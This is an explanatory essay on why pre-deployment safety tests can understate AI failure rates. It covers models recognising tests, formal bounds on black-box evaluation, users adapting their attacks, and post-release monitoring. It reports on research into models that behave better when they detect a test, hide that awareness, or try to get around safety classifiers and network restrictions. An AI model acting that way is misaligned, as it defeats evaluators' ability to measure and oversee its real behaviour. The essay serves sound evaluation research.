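Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies. Eleven of these models also appear in a published ranking from Petri, a tool that Anthropic developed to provoke serious misbehaviour in invented scenarios, and the two rankings ordered them almost identically. This agreement does not show that either ranking predicts serious failures because, as Sheahan and Carroll point out, common faults such as overcompliance or made-up facts might drive both. The other companies'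 real failure rates are private, so outsiders cannot check the WildChat estimates for those companies' models against actual use.

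## What if the model recognises the test, or users adapt to the model?

A language model can often tell a test from ordinary use, and it may behave differently when it does. Suppose test prompts contain a cue, such as an implausibly tidy scenario or the format of a well-known benchmark, and the system fails less often when the cue is present. The cue is part of the input, so formally this is covariate shift. But deployment inputs lack the cue, so they don't overlap with the test prompts. Every test prompt therefore has an importance weight of zero, and every deployment input has an infinite one. The developer can reweight her test data until the topics, languages and lengths match deployment, but she will still be measuring the failure rate with the cue present, which is lower than the rate in deployment.

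A model usually recognises only some of the test prompts, so the results still give the evaluator some information. If the model recognises a share r of the prompts, the failure rate on the whole test is at least (1 − r) times the rate on the unrecognised prompts, which the model takes to be real. An upper bound B on the test's failure rate therefore gives an upper bound of B/(1 − r) on the rate for unrecognised prompts. If 520 prompts produce no failures, B is 0.57%. The bound for unrecognised prompts is then 5.7% if the model recognised 90% of the test, and 57% if it recognised 99%. The evaluator has to know r to calculate these bounds, and they apply to deployment only if the unrecognised prompts resemble deployment inputs in every other way.

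### What testing from outside can miss

In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) calculates how wrong an evaluator can be when they see only a system's inputs and outputs. In the paper's setup, some inputs are triggers, which make up at most a share ε of test inputs and at least a share δ of deployment inputs. An unsafe model gives the same outputs as a safe one on all other inputs, but its expected loss on triggers differs by L. If the model recognises tests by some cue, a trigger is any input without that cue. The same mathematics applies when the model doesn't recognise tests, as with a self-driving car that met little snow in testing and is now used in a snowy region.

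A passive evaluator draws m inputs independently from the test population. With probability at least (1 − ε)ᵐ, none of them is a trigger. She then has no way to tell the two models apart, although their expected losses in deployment differ by at least δL. Srivastava proves that for at least one of the models, her average error must be at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

Suppose triggers make up one in 1,000 test prompts and 90% of deployment inputs. If the unsafe model fails on 20% of triggers and on nothing else, its failure rate in deployment is 18%, and the safe model's is zero. With 520 test prompts, (1 − ε)ᵐ is 59.4% and the bound is 2.7 percentage points. The bound could be twice as large, because when the two models' test results are identical, the best estimate is halfway between 0% and 18%, nine points from either. The 4 in the formula could therefore be a 2, which gives a bound of 5.3 points.

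The formula also assumes that every answer to a trigger looks different from a safe model's answer. If only the failures look different, a test of 520 prompts shows no failures 90% of the time, and the sharper bound is 8.1 points. Adding prompts helps if ε is above zero. About 3,000 give a 95% chance of including a trigger, by the same arithmetic as the zero-failure bound. If ε is zero, adding prompts doesn't reduce the error.

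An adaptive evaluator, such as a red team, chooses each prompt based on earlier answers and may go beyond the test population. Srivastava's construction removes this advantage by scattering the triggers at random over all possible inputs, so that every new prompt has the same chance ε of being a trigger. The bound becomes (εL/4)(1 − mε). But scattered triggers are just as rare in deployment as in the test. With the same ε and L, the unsafe model fails in only 0.02% of deployment cases on average, and the bound after 125 prompts is 0.004 percentage points. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a skilled red team would miss a model that fails 18% of the time.

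Srivastava gets a large gap against adaptive evaluators by assuming that whoever supplies the deployment inputs holds a secret key and uses it to put a trigger in every one. No evaluator with feasible computing power could find a trigger without the key. This resembles deliberate sabotage more than it resembles a model detecting a benchmark's style, since a red team can study that style and write more natural prompts.

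All these results also assume that the evaluator has no deployment inputs. In the passive example, a randomly chosen deployment input has a 90% chance of being a trigger, so even a small random sample would very likely include one and would change the problem substantially.

Srivastava's last theorem assumes the evaluator has such a sample and access to the model's internals. The evaluator uses a probe, a classifier that predicts from the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) whether each input is a trigger. If the probe is right on 90% of triggers and 90% of other inputs, estimating deployment risk to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 1.5 million samples from each population. Grading a random sample of about 18,400 deployment conversations gives the same precision.

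The theorem's proof also has an error in its correction for the probe's mistakes, which leaves out how rare triggers are. If one input in 1,000 is a trigger, and the model fails on every trigger and no other input, the formula puts the failure rate on triggers at about 1% instead of 100%. Access to internals is still useful for indicating which test prompts the model treated as tests, but it can't supply outcomes for inputs that nobody has tried.

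Srivastava acknowledges that these are worst-case models and that the bounds do not imply that ordinary trained models behave this way. Whether they do has to be tested empirically.

### How often models recognise tests

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out that recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it are separate things. Researchers measure each in a different way.

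The most direct way to measure whether a model recognises a test is to ask it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them which were which. They scored each model by its AUC, here the probability that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Scores ran from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and within each company's family, the newest model scored highest. Needham and colleagues (2025) had found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent tasks.

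These scores imply a large distance between the two populations. If their total variation distance is d, no classifier can have an AUC above 1 − (1 − d)²/2, so an AUC of 0.89 requires a distance of at least 0.53. A bound based on this distance would let the failure rate rise by at least 53 percentage points, which is too much for the bound to be useful.

Li and colleagues treat what a model reports when asked directly as an upper limit on what it would notice unprompted, provided it answers honestly. Their real transcripts came from public collections, and the scores depended partly on which model had written the replies. That effect accounted for 11% of the variation and remained after another model rewrote the last nine messages, so simulations that reuse old conversations may retain traces of the older model.

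The rate at which models mention a test unprompted varies much more. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed. They report that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training, while *Where we are on evaluation awareness* gives 10% to 15% for the same model in behavioural audits. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), the rate was below 5% in every condition for 11 of the 15 models. OpenAI's rates also varied widely between kinds of evaluation.

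A model that doesn't mention the test may still have recognised it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, trained simple probes on six open-weight models. At the best layer, the probes separated benchmark prompts from ordinary chats with an AUC above 0.7 in every model. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to an honesty benchmark showed no sign of awareness, and the probe's score barely predicted which answers would show it. Some of the separation may come from topic or other differences between grade-school maths problems and ordinary chats.

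Anthropic's researchers looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so. They used the method from *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), which trains one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. The researchers read descriptions from 50 random points in each response and flagged the response if any of them referred to a test. They flagged more than 5% of responses in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. They also flagged two of 50 real coding sessions, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.

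When the researchers made the prompts of 11 evaluations more realistic, measured recognition fell or stayed the same in all of them. But they caution that the measure isn't calibrated. In a blackmail scenario, it found less recognition than the model expressed openly, because the 50 points often missed the relevant passage, so a developer can't use these percentages as r in the formula B/(1 − r). Anthropic also describes recognition in the later Claude Mythos 5 as significant and not always verbalised.

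### How much behaviour changes

In *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3*, the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute compared responses that mentioned a test with responses that did not. About 3% to 6% of responses mentioned a test, and these refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often. Even at the top of both ranges, this raises the overall refusal rate by only about 1.1 points. That is small for a system that complies with 20% of harmful requests, but it could hide most of the failures of a system that complies with 1.5%.

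The comparison leaves out cases where the model recognises a test without saying so. It may also exaggerate the effect, because the model would often refuse prompts that look like tests anyway. *Tracing eval awareness* therefore compared different answers to the same question, and found that the gap in refusals varied widely over training. In *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace*, six models refused test prompts 7.5 to 13.0 points more often than deployment-style ones. The two sets contained different prompts, so here too signs of a test may explain only part of the difference.

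Experiments that directly alter a model's test awareness give better evidence of cause. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, adjusted activations associated with this awareness. Reducing it raised the rate at which Qwen3 carried out harmful tasks from 20.1% to 41.8%, but lowered QwQ's rate from 36.2% to 28.8%. One explanation is that test awareness can lead a model to refuse because the scenario looks like a safety test, or to comply because the scenario appears to have no real consequences.

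The effect of recognising a test also depends on which kind of test the model identifies. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) reports that Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 points more often when its reasoning described a test of ability than when it described a test of safety. In the paper's controlled comparison on 52 prompts, refusals differed by 21.9 points, but only by 4.6 points without the 21 most influential prompts. A developer who knows only that her model recognised the test therefore can't tell whether the measured failure rate is too low or too high.

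The evidence suggests that the misbehaviour rate measured in testing is too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed the model's internal features linked to fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more.

Mentions of testing can also disappear from a model's reasoning without any change in its behaviour. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to write code in a slightly different style during tests. After they removed every detected mention of testing from the reasoning, a gap of 7.0 points remained in the main model and 65.3 points in a smaller one. The researchers trained this habit deliberately, so the result doesn't show how common it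 is. On the other side, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' statements about being tested have little effect on what they do.

Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned testing too often for the results to be reliable. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators need access to models' internals for this reason. The other remedy is to restore overlap by testing on inputs taken from real use, as OpenAI's simulations do.

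### Users who search for failures

Inputs collected from real use go out of date, partly because users respond to the system. Suppose 0.1% of today's prompts make the system fail, and in each round users repeat those prompts ten times as often as the rest. The odds of failure then rise tenfold per round, so the failure rate goes from 0.1% to 1.0% and then to 9.1%, even though the system hasn't changed and the first day's logs gave the correct rate for that day. A cap on the density ratio would have to rise about tenfold each round to stay valid.

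Attackers also make more attempts than testers. If each attack independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, a product that receives 5,000 attacks a day has a 95% chance of at least one successful attack within about 14 hours. Once one attacker finds a working prompt, others can copy it.

Prinster and colleagues proved that conformal sets can keep their coverage under practically any joint distribution, which in principle covers this situation. As in weighted conformal prediction, the weight of a case is the probability that it came last. In general, this is the total density of the orderings that end with that case, divided by the total density of all orderings. When inputs depend on earlier data, some orderings are more likely than others, and the developer has to calculate the density of each one, of which there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for twenty cases.

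The calculation is easier under what Prinster and colleagues call feedback covariate shift. Each input may depend on all earlier inputs and outcomes, but a given input always has the same outcome probabilities. These probabilities then appear in every ordering and cancel. Suppose the calibration inputs are independent draws with density p, and only the new input depends on what came before. The weight of case i is then proportional to

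q(xᵢ | the other cases) / p(xᵢ),

where q is the density with which users would choose xᵢ after seeing all the other cases, in any order. This is an importance weight, but it requires the developer to know how users would have behaved after a different history. For instance, she needs the probability that someone would send a known jailbreak today if nobody had tried it before.

Prinster and colleagues had this knowledge because their algorithm chose the inputs. In one simulation, the algorithm searched for fluorescent proteins, favouring those a neural network predicted would be brightest. Their prediction sets kept the target coverage over ten rounds, while ordinary conformal prediction and a method that accounted for only one round of feedback fell below it. To keep the computation manageable, they used the selection probabilities from only the last three or four rounds. Some intervals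 were infinite, a sign that the search had moved too far from the calibration data.

A developer is in a similar position if she sets the probabilities with which an automated red team picks its attacks. She could then make a valid claim about that red team's next attack. She has no such probabilities for human attackers, who also exchange techniques out of her sight. If she patches the system in response to an attack, the outcome probabilities for that input change and no longer cancel.

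### Monitoring after release

Monitoring doesn't require a model of how users choose their prompts, but someone has to grade the conversations. A sequential test lets the developer check a claim after every graded conversation without adding to the risk of a false alarm. Suppose she claims that the failure rate is at most 0.1% and wants to detect a rise to 0.5%. She starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 0.5/0.1 = 5 after each failure, and multiplies it by 0.995/0.999, or about 0.996, after each conversation without a failure.

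If the chance of failure at each step, given everything that has happened so far, never exceeds 0.1%, the expected score never rises. By Ville's inequality, the score then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, so she raises the alarm at that point. This bound holds however users adapt, because the claim under test is about the chance of failure at each step, whatever led up to it.

If the true rate is 0.5% from the start, the alarm goes off after about 740 to 1,140 graded conversations on average, which contain four to six failures. If she grades a random 1% of conversations, users will have encountered several hundred failures by then. A rise that follows a long period with few failures takes longer to detect, because the score shrinks during that period. She can restart the score regularly, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

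Adaptive conformal inference, the rule that adjusts a threshold after each outcome, limits violations directly. With a target of 0.1% and a step size of 0.02, the level starts at 0.1% and can't fall below −2%. Opoku and Banahene's proof then implies at most 0.001T + 1.05 violations in the first T prompts, even if an attacker can see the threshold and chooses every prompt. But the rule achieves this by making the system abstain or send everything to a human after a violation. One violation lowers the level to about −1.9%, where the threshold is infinite, and each later prompt raises it by only 0.002 percentage points, so this lasts for at least 949 prompts. With a step size of 0.0001, each violation lowers the level less, but the limit rises to 0.001T + 11 violations.

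Opoku and Banahene also bound the chance of a violation on the next prompt, which is closer to what a user cares about. This bound assumes that past and present risk scores are independent once the prompts are known. That assumption fails if users choose prompts because of earlier results. Even when the assumption holds, the allowance for sampling error at 95% confidence is about 10 percentage points with an effective sample size of 500.

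Both kinds of monitoring respond only to failures that have already happened, so neither can prevent the first severe one. Both also count a trivial failure the same as a catastrophic one. If each conversation has a one in ten million chance of a severe failure, then at a million conversations a day there is a 95% chance of at least one within 30 days. A monitor that tracks only severe failures records nothing before the first one occurs.

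Milder incidents can give earlier warning. In its assessment of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that internal monitoring caught attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Incidents can also change the developer's estimate of more serious risks. After disclosures about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low".
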